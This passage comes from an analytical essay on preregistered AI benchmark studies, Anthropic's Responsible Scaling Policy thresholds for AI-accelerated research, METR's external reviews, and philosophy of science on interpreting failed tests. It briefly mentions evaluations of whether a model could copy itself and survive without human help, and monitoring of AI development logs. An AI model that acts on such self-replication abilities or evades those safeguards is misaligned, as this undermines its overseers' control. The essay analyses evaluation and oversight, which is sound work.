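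Panossian sealed the plan with an independent timestamp. Almost two hours later, a public source of random numbers determined which half of each of the 16 batches got which layout, so nobody could have fitted the analysis to the assignment. The plan had 27 criteria. Panossian applied them to two kinds of test, one that changed a single input to the programs and one that changed two, and analysed each in two ways, using either the raw sizes of the programs' responses or their ranks. That made 108 checks, and the plan tied each outcome to a text:

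| Outcome | What Panossian could write |
|---|---|
| All 108 checks pass | One prepared paragraph and one prepared technical sentence |
| The run is valid but at least one check fails | The hypothesis "was not supported under the frozen SPECFORM conditions", followed by every failed check and the estimates |
| The run breaks an integrity rule | The study was invalid, and no conclusion follows |

Only 19 checks passed, so the verdict was "not supported". One result would nevertheless have made a good headline. Panossian measured the effect of the layout in each batch as

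M = 2(d₁ − d₂) / (d₁ + d₂)

where d₁ is the distance between the two models' programs with connected sentences and d₂ is the distance with labelled lines. The plan required an average M of at least 0.15. In the two-input test, the raw analysis gave 0.517, with a probability of about 0.001 of arising by chance. It was the only one of 20 main tests to survive a correction for their number. The analysis of ranks gave just 0.069.

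The plan required both analyses to reach 0.15, so Panossian couldn't report the larger figure as a success or even offer it as a consolation. But the plan didn't specify which analysis to trust if their estimates of the effect's size differed, and they differed greatly. In a single batch, an M of 0.517 means that labelled lines bring the programs 41% closer together, while 0.069 means 7%. A few extreme batches may have inflated the raw average. Or the rank result may be too low because ranking compresses the differences that M measures, which would also have made 0.15 harder to reach with ranks. Panossian thought of this second explanation only after seeing the results.

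Because 89 checks failed, the verdict is the same whichever explanation is right. The verdict is only weak evidence that layout makes no difference. A rule that requires all 108 checks to pass will reject many modest but real effects, and Panossian included no case with a known effect to show that the method could detect one.

The integrity rule caused more trouble. Three runs of the two-input test timed out while a local program was checking the study's timestamp files, and Panossian repeated the runs. The plan allowed only one attempt per run, so the software marked this part of the study invalid. Panossian reported it as valid and "not supported", arguing that the fault occurred before the program read any of the data and that every stored file still matched its record.

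That judgement is sensible given the data, but the plan was meant to rule it out. Panossian had put validity first so that no one could decide, after seeing the numbers, whether a fault was fatal or cosmetic. The paper also describes the rule inconsistently. In one place Panossian identifies the failed check with a condition on the registered list of invalidating faults, and in another writes that every condition on that list held. The judgement made little difference here, because the hypothesis needed both tests to pass and the one-input test had already failed. If both had passed, the same judgement would have let an invalid study count as support for the hypothesis.

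### Locked pass marks for invented physics

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether models can work out unfamiliar laws of nature, and similarly fixed in advance how its results would be read. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read ten or twelve everyday observations from a world with different physics, then had to infer its rules, restate them in a form that someone else could apply, and predict new events. Each model made five attempts per world, and one wrong prediction failed the whole attempt.

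Before each round, Zhang put the prompts, predictions and pass criteria in a file and recorded its hash, a code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a character. Zhang also marked the locked file with a tag in the project's version history. A hash is good evidence that a file hasn't changed since outsiders first saw the hash. But a project's owner can rewrite its history, so a tag alone is weaker proof of the date than Panossian's independent timestamp.

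| World | Its main rule | Passed | Passed, ignoring how the rules were organised |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | A body's speed depends on the push acting on it now | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Aristotelian | Heavy things fall faster, and pushed things stop when the push ends | 6 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | Everything measurable loses 1% of its value each second | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

In the first two worlds, a model also had to organise its rules well, without repetition and with links between them. Zhang dropped this requirement for Decay World. The last column applies the Decay World standard to all three worlds, using Zhang's results for each attempt. Zhang had ranked the worlds by difficulty before any experiment, and the resulting pass counts of 9, 6 and 0 match that ranking better than Zhang's 6, 6 and 0. Zhang kept to the stricter definition and conceded that the pass counts didn't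 confirm the ranking. With 15 attempts per world, the difference between 9 and 6 could easily be due to chance.

The locked predictions also included a wrong one. Zhang had expected models in Decay World to go wrong mainly by inventing a hidden quantity, such as energy, and treating it as what really decayed. Of the eight attempts that failed to infer the rules, only one did this. More often, the model didn't see that a spring, a cooling cup, a spinning top and an orbiting marble all decayed at the same rate.

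The models brought in energy later, in the calculations. Of 60 numerical predictions, 37 were right, 23 had the right direction but the wrong size, and none had the wrong direction. Many of the wrong sizes came from models that applied the decay to energy and calculated the answer from that. For example, a spring that starts with a 10 cm swing and loses 1% of it each second should swing about 3.7 cm after 100 seconds, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. A spring's energy depends on the square of its swing, so a model that takes the 1% off the energy instead gets about 6.1 cm. In a dated file, Zhang had predicted a trap of this kind in the step of inferring rules, and reported that it was rare there. Without that file, it would have been easy to present the calculation errors as the predicted trap.

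The pass counts for the first two worlds come from a second locked round, in which Zhang added a paragraph to the prompt asking for the smallest possible set of rules with links between them. Pass rates rose in both worlds. Zhang disclosed this, and the second round produced new data, as Kane's approach requires after a revision. But a researcher who locks each round can still run rounds until one looks better, and readers who see only "6 of 15" won't know that an earlier prompt did worse.

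The criteria also needed interpreting. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, judged every answer, and they disagreed often enough in all three worlds to trigger a human audit. In each world's first audited round, the audit upheld the OpenAI judge's verdict in 14 of 17 disputes about Aristotelian physics but only 2 of 12 about F = mv. So the judges reached different verdicts from the same fixed wording, and either one alone would have got many of these cases wrong. Zhang calls preregistration "a floor and not a ceiling" for this reason.

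### Thresholds for quantities nobody had measured

Panossian's threshold of 0.15 was a poor fit for one of the two analyses. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, had a worse problem of the same type, because no instrument like theirs could have met their thresholds. They wanted to use language models to judge partly finished solutions to arithmetic problems, and required the judge to pass a stability test first. In one campaign, the rankings from repeated judgements had to have a correlation of at least 0.90, but it was only 0.40. In another, the judge ranked ten candidates, and 99 of 100 identical requests had to produce exactly the same order the next day, but only 78 did.

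They ended both campaigns there, as their plan required. The commitment prevented an easy escape, because the same 100 repeats look quite different under other measures:

| Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|
| Same order for all ten candidates (the registered measure) | 78% |
| Same candidate in first place | 95% |
| Same order within each pair of candidates | 98.6% |

Someone who chose the measure after seeing the results could have called the judge nearly stable. That might have been fair for a project that needed only the top candidate, so the measure should match the claim it is meant to support.

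However, Zhu and Zhang set both thresholds without measuring how much such judges normally vary. In the first campaign, they also didn't check whether the candidate solutions differed enough to rank. In about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all right or all wrong, and the judge's scores for them were often almost identical. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot with about 2% of the study's calls would have shown that neither threshold was reachable. In Kane's terms, they started the appraisal stage before finishing the development stage.

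They also corrected one of their own explanations. They had called the changed rankings "overnight drift", which implied that the model behind the service had changed between the two days. They treated this post hoc explanation as a conjecture and registered a new experiment to test it, repeating the requests five times a day on two days. Typical agreement was 80.5% within a day and 80.0% between days, so the wait had no measurable effect.

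### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

The main difficulty with preregistration in language research is that anyone can run a released model before registering a plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers develop their method on current models, register it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and then run it on the first eligible model to come out. They can't tune their prompts to that model before registering because it hasn't been released yet.

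Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by people or by AI. The true share of AI reviews should be zero, because the reviews predate widely available chatbots. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries and said which of two consecutive days had fewer calories. The later day had fewer about half the time. A result counted as a hack if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI or chose the later day at least 53% of the time.

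| | Hacks on one model | Failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| Registered test, both tasks | 7 | 6 (86%) |

The last row shows their own use of the protocol. They registered the study on 25 March 2026, and xAI's Grok 4.20 became the first eligible model six days later. Seven hacks had worked on GPT-5.4, the most recent earlier model, and one of them also worked on Grok.

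The food-diary results are less impressive than 73% suggests, because the threshold for a hack, 53 out of 100, was so low. Someone answering by coin toss would reach it about 31% of the time, and would then usually fall short on the next try. Thomas and colleagues say that statistical significance at the usual 5% level would take 59%, and only two of the 44 hacks reached that. In their full results, settings that had not produced a hack on one model produced one on the next in 31 of 129 cases (24%), almost as often as settings that had (12 of 44, or 27%). Most hacks on this task were therefore probably noise.

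The peer reviews are better evidence that a hack can depend on more than luck. Settings that had worked on one model worked on the next in 26% of cases, compared with 10% for settings that had not worked on the first. Registration blocked most, but not all, of these hacks.

Registration also blocked hacks from some settings much less often than average. Ten of the 12 food-diary hacks that carried over came from two of the 11 settings, one that included worked examples in the prompt and one that made the model's word choices less random. Registration blocked only a third of the 15 hacks those two settings had produced. This pattern is visible only in hindsight. When Thomas and colleagues simulated researchers who registered either the most extreme setting on the latest model or the one that had worked most often so far, the protocol still blocked at least 60% of the hacks.

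They departed from their registration in one respect, by adding GPT-5.4, which was not on the registered list of pilot models. They wrote that they added it for completeness and that it did not affect the confirmatory analysis. But all seven hacks in the registered test come from GPT-5.4. With GPT-5.3, the latest model before it, there would have been five hacks, and none would have worked on Grok. The addition made their result slightly worse, so nobody could accuse them of adding the model to help their case. It still shows how easily a small change can affect the main figure unnoticed.

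Thomas and colleagues argue that waiting for a newer model is not enough without registration, because four of the six models released after their registration could still be hacked by at least one of the 11 settings. A researcher who was free to search would often have found such a setting. Registration protects against this by making researchers choose the setting before the model exists. The delay is short, since for someone registering on a random day during their study, the median wait for the next eligible model was about ten days. The protocol doesn't prevent researchers from registering many plans privately and reporting only the one that works. Public registries reduce that risk by flagging near-duplicates or by making every plan public after a set period.

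## Company safety policies that tie a test result to an action

Zhu and Zhang ended two campaigns because their registered plan required it, and lost little beyond the work already done. An AI company that ties a test result to an action can lose much more, because it may have to delay a product or spend heavily on security. The company also usually writes the rule, runs the test and decides what the result means.

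These rules rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous or research-accelerating ability that trigger stated safeguards once a model reaches them. One such ability is helping people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. Anthropic sets out its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023 and revised eight times by July 2026. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) traces the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research from its introduction in 2024 until November 2026, when Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met.

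### Ruling an ability out

At first, in its 2023 policy, Anthropic planned to rely on tests chosen in advance. For example, it would give a model a list of smaller tasks to find out whether the model could survive and copy itself without human help. A model that could do half of them at least 10% of the time would have reached the threshold.

Like ARC Prize's games, these tests are more informative when a model fails than when it passes. A low score rules out the dangerous ability, provided the testers have tried hard to get the model's best performance. Because the real task is harder than the test, a high score shows only that the test can no longer rule the ability out.

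When a test leaves doubt, what the company must do depends on the burden of proof. The 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to be released with the existing safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so doubt meant that more protection was required. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold, though it had not established that it had. Under the July 2026 text, by contrast, the threshold for AI research is met "if we determine" that one of two conditions holds, so doubt leaves the threshold unmet.

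In October 2024, Anthropic had already replaced prespecified tests with a required affirmative case, a written argument that a model was far enough from the thresholds. It said that predefined tests may miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. In *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, an online discussion of the revision, one critic objected that the decision now lay with a chief executive who was "hugely incentivized" to release models. Another participant replied that the old policy had never fully specified any evaluation.

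An affirmative case is closer to what Kane recommends, because it is an argument about the ability and can use more evidence than a single score. But outsiders can see whether a model has passed a published test, whereas the company itself judges whether its argument is good enough.

### New thresholds, new tests and new readings

A company can reach a different verdict by changing the ability threshold, by changing the test for the same threshold, perhaps because models have saturated the old one, or by interpreting the same test result differently. A new threshold appears in the policy, and a new test usually appears in the report on a model, but a new interpretation may leave no trace unless the company wrote down the old one.

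| Date | What Anthropic changed | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development | New threshold |
| October 2024 | Replaced prespecified evaluations with an affirmative case | New test |
| March 2025 | Split the threshold into two levels: automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating effective scaling (growth in computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) | New threshold |
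| February 2026 | Described the acceleration as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | New threshold |
| April 2026 | Defined the doubling more precisely | Mostly clarification |
| July 2026 | Excluded cases where overall progress is steady or slowing | New threshold |

The April revision was needed because readers could take the February wording to mean that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Anthropic said the new definition did not significantly change the substance, although the changelog also lists "some substantive changes" to fit the original intent.

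The July text gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other concerns the pace of progress, and part of it amounts to

*r* ≥ 2 × max(*e*, *f*)

where *r* is the rate of progress that Anthropic observes or expects, *e* is the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and *f* is the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, so that if the trend continues, progress is likely to accelerate even more.

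Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, which gives a combined 9-fold increase. At double the rate, the combined increase in one year is 81-fold (9 × 9).

The July exclusion covers cases where AI only offsets a slowdown in progress. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its old best rate without AI, and AI restores the old rate, then AI has doubled progress compared with what would have happened (*r* = 1 and *e* = 0.5). But *f* = 1, so the threshold requires a rate of 2. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might continue without speeding up, while the threshold is supposed to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. The exclusion probably made no difference to Anthropic's August risk report, because the company's measured progress was speeding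 up at the time. The timing still looks suspicious, since the change came a week before the date the report covers.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have chosen other multiples and baselines. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set its highest threshold for self-improvement at either a superhuman research agent (a leading indicator) or producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months (a lagging indicator). A lower threshold compared the model's effect to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career assistant, which is closer to the productivity reading that Anthropic rejected. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework had a threshold for models that could substantially accelerate AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. A fivefold speed-up is much easier to recognise than a twofold one,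 but a company that waits for it will be warned later.

### After the tests saturated

By February 2026 the task-based tests were no longer informative. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report published with the model, Anthropic said that the model had saturated most of its automated tests of AI research. The company relied mainly on a staff survey instead, in which none of 16 employees thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0*, a summary of that month's rewrite of the policy, quotes the company as saying that "confidently ruling this out is becoming difficult".

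METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, tests AI companies' models. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment for this but does accept free use of the models. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. It criticised the small sample, coarse questions and framing of the report's survey, and noted its earlier finding that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. The rest of the evidence was mostly unpublished. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

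Anthropic also used a capability index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, to see whether progress was speeding up. In April 2026, it found that the recent trend for Claude Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a third-party summary. Most of that range is above two, but Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the threshold because it attributed the change to human research. It was less confident in this decision than it had been for any earlier model. The decision therefore depended on Anthropic's explanation of the trend, which was even harder for outsiders to check than the trend itself.

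*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's next report, reports that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence.

### METR's estimates

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version as adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

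The public sentence was literally true, but nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

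METR also carried out a longer investigation, which took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

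The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends both below and above 2, so it neither rules out a doubling of progress nor establishes one. Anthropic's obligation therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic would have to act if it had to rule out the doubling, but could carry on as before if someone had to show that progress had doubled.

The policy also requires a comparison with what would have happened without AI. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident faster growth in computing power did not explain it. If the causes add up, other factors contributed 0.18 of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate. Progress without AI would then have been 1.18 times the old rate, and doubling that requires 2.36 times the old rate. If AI's share stayed at 80% as progress sped up, the observed rate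 would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to meet the condition, and 2.7 is near the top of METR's interval.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, instead argued from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra 2026). The rough calculation above doesn't support her claim if only observed progress counts, but the policy also counts expected progress.

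Readers can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Even those who saw the evidence could interpret much of it in several ways. METR does not certify compliance either. METR (2026) noted that its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 did not set out to check any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

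### Met by expectation

Anthropic announced its verdict in the paperwork for its stock market listing, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of that paperwork. On 2 November the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November it wrote in the listing paperwork that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The statements of 9 and 10 November are compatible because the first is about one model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

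Including expectations in the threshold makes sense for a safety policy because a company that waits for benchmark scores to show that progress has doubled will act late. The research behind those scores will already be finished. But the policy doesn't specify how soon the expected doubling must arrive or how likely it must be. A company could declare the threshold met years in advance because it thinks AI will eventually automate research, or it could always avoid acting by calling its forecasts too uncertain. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it expected to accelerate progress, or by how much.

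The word "expect" was in the July text, so Anthropic did not invent a new criterion in November. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic read the same evidence in a new way. In August, with an indicator at 1.97 in the summer and faster progress on the way, it could arguably have expected a doubling already. But new evidence had arrived by November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that results from unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The public record fits either explanation. If Anthropic had published its forecast in August, readers could easily tell whether it had changed its forecast or its reading.

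### What the threshold triggers

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to stop training a model that reached a threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this pledge partly because it saw little sense in binding itself while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic argued in the rewritten policy that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

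According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, some of Anthropic's former commitments became recommendations for the whole industry. At the threshold for AI research, Anthropic still plans to log all critical AI development, have AI search the logs for trouble, run ambitious security projects, and test its models' alignment systematically. It describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals on which it will grade itself, not as hard commitments. Its promises to delay development apply only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead.

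One firmer obligation is outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. The November declaration was about the pace of research, and Anthropic had just judged that its newest released model had not crossed the threshold. Read literally, the policy may therefore require nothing new for Anthropic's next risk report. The company wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

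In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy, objects that nothing in the new version of the policy is a commitment. That goes too far, since the policy still obliges Anthropic to publish regular risk reports, but he is mostly right about this threshold. Anthropic's worry about competitors is a serious reason to weaken a promise to pause, but it has no bearing on whether a model has reached a threshold.

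Weakening the required action may have made Anthropic more candid about whether it had met the threshold. A company that must stop training when it meets a threshold has a strong motive to find that it hasn't, but by November 2026 Anthropic could declare the threshold met without stopping anything.

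## What the cases share, and which later objections could have been foreseen

Anthropic declared its threshold met based on what it expected, and readers could check that its policy had included the word "expect" since July. Most of the other disputes are less completely documented. The table pairs nine claims with an objection that followed each result. Webb's team, Apple's researchers and Anthropic based their claims on results they already had, while the other six claims came before the disputed results.

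| Claim on record | Who made it | Objection after the result | Had anyone raised it earlier? | Did a check exist at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that can beat anyone at chess will be generally intelligent | Hofstadter, 1979 | A machine can win at chess without thinking | Only as a general doubt about machine thought, in Searle's work | Yes: ask a strong chess program a simple question about the board |
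| Only background knowledge can produce the right answers to Winograd schemas | Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012 | A system can resolve pronouns without common sense | Hofstadter, in a private email in 2011 | In part: systems could have explained their answers, but the organisers saw no way to grade explanations |
| A score of 85% on ARC-AGI-1 counts as solving it | ARC Prize, June 2024 | A score needs its cost beside it | Yes: ARC Prize, about o1, three months before o3 | Yes: publish the cost per puzzle |
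| GPT-3 can solve a broad range of analogy problems | Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022 | Shuffled alphabets also test counting | In part: Webb's team had made the general point about physical reasoning | Yes: give the model a list of which letter follows which |
| Reasoning models lack general problem-solving ability | Apple's researchers, 2025 | Some of the river puzzles have no solution | Not about this test | Yes: run a search program on each puzzle |
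| A language model that solves Olympiad problem 3 or 6 has made a leap in writing proofs | Epoch AI, July 2025 | Problem 3 was unusually easy that year | In part: Christiano's bet had a rule against a similar mistake | Yes: define a hard problem by an expert's rating |
| Official scores without a harness measure only the model's intelligence | ARC Prize, March 2026 | The test software threw away the model's reasoning | In part: ARC Prize had discussed memory, but as a problem for agent designers | Yes: rerun the games with the reasoning kept |
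| AGI arrives when a system matches human learning efficiency | ARC Prize's preview page | Small games are too narrow to show AGI | Yes: Chollet, in March 2026 | No: the page didn't say what the system had to learn |
| AI has not yet doubled the pace of Anthropic's research | Anthropic, August 2026 | Expected progress counts too | Yes: Anthropic's policy, in July | No: the policy gave no date or probability for the expected doubling |

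Eight of the nine objections had at least a partial precedent, and someone could have fully checked six of the claims at the time. The two claims without a check were worded too vaguely to test. People remember these cases because they caused arguments, so the proportions may not hold for benchmarks in general, and hindsight makes a check look more obvious than it was. Still, someone could usually have thought of the objection, and the problem was that nobody ran an easy check.

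### Five ways a reading can change

The mildest change is to narrow the claim, as Lewis and Mitchell did when they limited their title to the GPT models they had tested. Kane allows such retreats, but *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) adds the condition that the narrower claim be specified in advance. In its invented example, a firm is deciding how far to trust an AI tool for legal research. If the claim that the tool can handle termination clauses fails, the firm may fall back on a narrower use it had already specified, such as search suggestions on one type of file. It may not check which requests the tool got right and then say those were the target all along, because almost any system gets something right, and a claim chosen to match those successes can hardly fail.

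Hofstadter took a more drastic step in 1996 by dropping a warrant. Davis and Morgenstern later did the same when they stopped believing that resolving a pronoun takes common sense. Dropping a warrant affects every score that relied on it, so they can no longer count the rise from 58% to 90% as progress in common sense. Low scores can still be evidence, however. A system with common sense should find the schemas easy, so failing them still points to a gap in common sense.

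A new rebuttal keeps the warrant and adds an exception to it, as Webb's team did with counting. Some exceptions are necessary. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) calls it "auxiliary oversight" to assume that a failure always shows a missing ability. The test-taker may instead lack an enabler, something it relies on but wasn't given, or the cause may be interference, as when a bilingual child's other language gets in the way on a vocabulary test. GPT-5.6 Sol lacked an enabler because its reasoning was discarded. Interference may explain why models in Zhang's invented physics applied the decay to energy, but those failures still count, because Zhang was partly testing whether models could set ordinary physics aside.

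ARC Prize also changed the test conditions, first with the April baseline and then with the Provider Adapter. Scores from before and after such a change are comparable only if someone runs the same model under both conditions, as ARC Prize did with GPT-6 Astra.

Finally, a field can seem to contradict itself because journalists quote different people before and after a test. Suppose Ann says beforehand that a pass would show reasoning, and Bob says it wouldn't. Journalists quote Ann before the test and Bob after it. Readers conclude that the experts have changed their standards, although neither has. In the chess dispute, Hofstadter reversed himself, but Searle had doubted all along that machines could think. Finding out whether opinion has shifted requires asking the same people before and after the test.

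Substitution is especially easy when a word has many meanings. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that a survey two decades ago found more than seventy definitions of intelligence in the technical literature. With so many definitions, an admirer of a system can usually find one it meets, and a critic can find one it fails. When researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in an early frontier model, people largely agreed about what the model did but argued about whether it counted. Chollet avoided some of this trouble with the word "reasoning" by distinguishing, in the June 2024 interview with Patel, between fetching a memorised solution template and building a new program on the spot. He said that only the second was hard. Six months later, when he credited o3 with building new programs, readers knew what he meant.

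### Which assumption failed

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued early in the twentieth century that a hypothesis predicts nothing by itself. To get a prediction, a physicist also needs assumptions about the instruments and the surroundings. If *H* is the hypothesis, *A₁* to *Aₙ* are the other assumptions and *O* is the predicted observation, the argument runs:

If *H* and *A₁* and … and *Aₙ*, then *O*

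Not *O*

Therefore at least one of *H*, *A₁*, …, *Aₙ* is false

The experiment doesn't show which one. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all knowledge and added that a person can keep any belief "come what may" by changing enough others. Philosophers call the combined point the Duhem–Quine thesis.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two examples from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Their calculations led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the theory, they proposed another planet, Vulcan. The two proposals were equally reasonable before anyone looked for the planets, but Vulcan did not exist. Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's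 orbit.

Sol's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 was a failure of this type. The expectation of a high score rested on the hypothesis that Sol could learn new games and the assumption that the software let it remember what it had learned. OpenAI's retest showed that the assumption was false. Even with its memory intact, Sol scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, so lost memory didn't explain the whole shortfall.

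A surprising success leaves the same choice about which belief to give up. When a model got 90% of the Winograd schemas right in 2019, at least one of three beliefs had to be wrong: that the schemas required common sense, that the items contained no giveaways, or that machines had no common sense. "WinoGrande" mainly attributed the result to giveaways in the items, while Davis and Morgenstern came to reject the belief that the schemas required common sense. An optimist could have concluded that machines had acquired it. The score was consistent with all three explanations, and researchers made headway in choosing among them only by testing models on new items and damaged sentences.

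How far a failure should lower someone's confidence in an ability depends on how much they trusted the test conditions. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has the ability (*H*) and, independently, a 90% chance that the conditions let it show the ability (*A*). Suppose also that the model passes only if both are true. Then, after a failure,

P(*H* | fail) = P(*H*) × P(not *A*) / (1 − P(*H*) × P(*A*)) = 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.55 = 9%

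If the reader had only 60% confidence in the conditions, the answer would be 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.7, or 29%. A defender can therefore make any failure count for less by deciding afterwards that the conditions never looked very good. This is much harder if the defender has already published the 90% figure.

Laudan argues in *Demystifying Underdetermination* that Quine's remark does not justify every excuse, because an excuse can be logically possible and still be unreasonable to accept. He takes the point from Duhem, who thought that some opinions are "perfectly unreasonable" even though they involve no contradiction. But that leaves open how to recognise an unreasonable excuse.

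### Whether the revision predicts anything new

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging a series of revisions instead of a single one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he described a research programme as a hard core of central claims surrounded by a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions. When a prediction fails, scientists may keep the core and change the belt. The programme is progressive if each new version predicts something that its predecessor and its rivals did not, and some of these predictions come true. It is degenerating if the new versions only explain away what has already happened, or if their new predictions keep failing. Lakatos wrote in *Science as Successful Prediction* that a theory is acceptable "only if it leads to the discovery of novel facts".

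Lakatos later accepted an amendment by Elie Zahar that lets some old facts count in a theory's favor. Astronomers had known about Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein explained it, but his theory deserves credit because he had not designed it for that purpose. Objections to benchmarks can earn credit in the same way. OpenAI devised its explanation about discarded reasoning for Sol in July. In September, the same explanation also accounted for an oddity in Astra's results, which were better with no reasoning than with a little under the Standard harness.

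Chollet's response to o3's success meets this standard fairly well. He kept his core belief that current systems fall short of human general intelligence, but gave up the belief that language models can't adapt to new puzzles. He also predicted, in ARC Prize's December 2024 post, that ARC-AGI-2 might bring o3's score below 30%, while a smart person would still score over 95%. Someone who thought that 87.5% meant near-human ability would have expected o3 to do much better than that, and Chollet's forecast held up. He deserves only partial credit, because he had already seen early test data and wrote only that the score would "potentially" fall so far.

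Lawsen's defence of the models that failed Apple's Tower of Hanoi test did worse. Lawsen argued that the collapse did not show an inability to reason. After the arithmetic about output limits failed, Lawsen's replacement explanation implied that models would list correct moves until they stopped, but Apple had already found illegal moves. The claim that the collapse did not show an inability to reason later got a better defence. If small slips accumulate, accuracy should fall as the list of moves gets longer, even when the number of disks stays at ten, and a 2026 experiment found that it does.

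A degenerating programme can therefore recover, and Lakatos himself failed to foresee one such recovery. With his encouragement, his colleague Urbach argued in 1974 that the attempt to explain group differences in IQ by environment was degenerating. Thirteen years later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Flynn effect showed large IQ differences between generations, which heredity could not explain. A poor record is a reason to trust a defence less for now, but not a reason to stop anyone from looking for a better one.

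### Whether the claim could have failed

Lakatos asks what a revision predicts. The philosopher Deborah Mayo asks how hard the test was. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, sets two conditions for counting data as evidence for a claim:

1. The claim agrees with the data.
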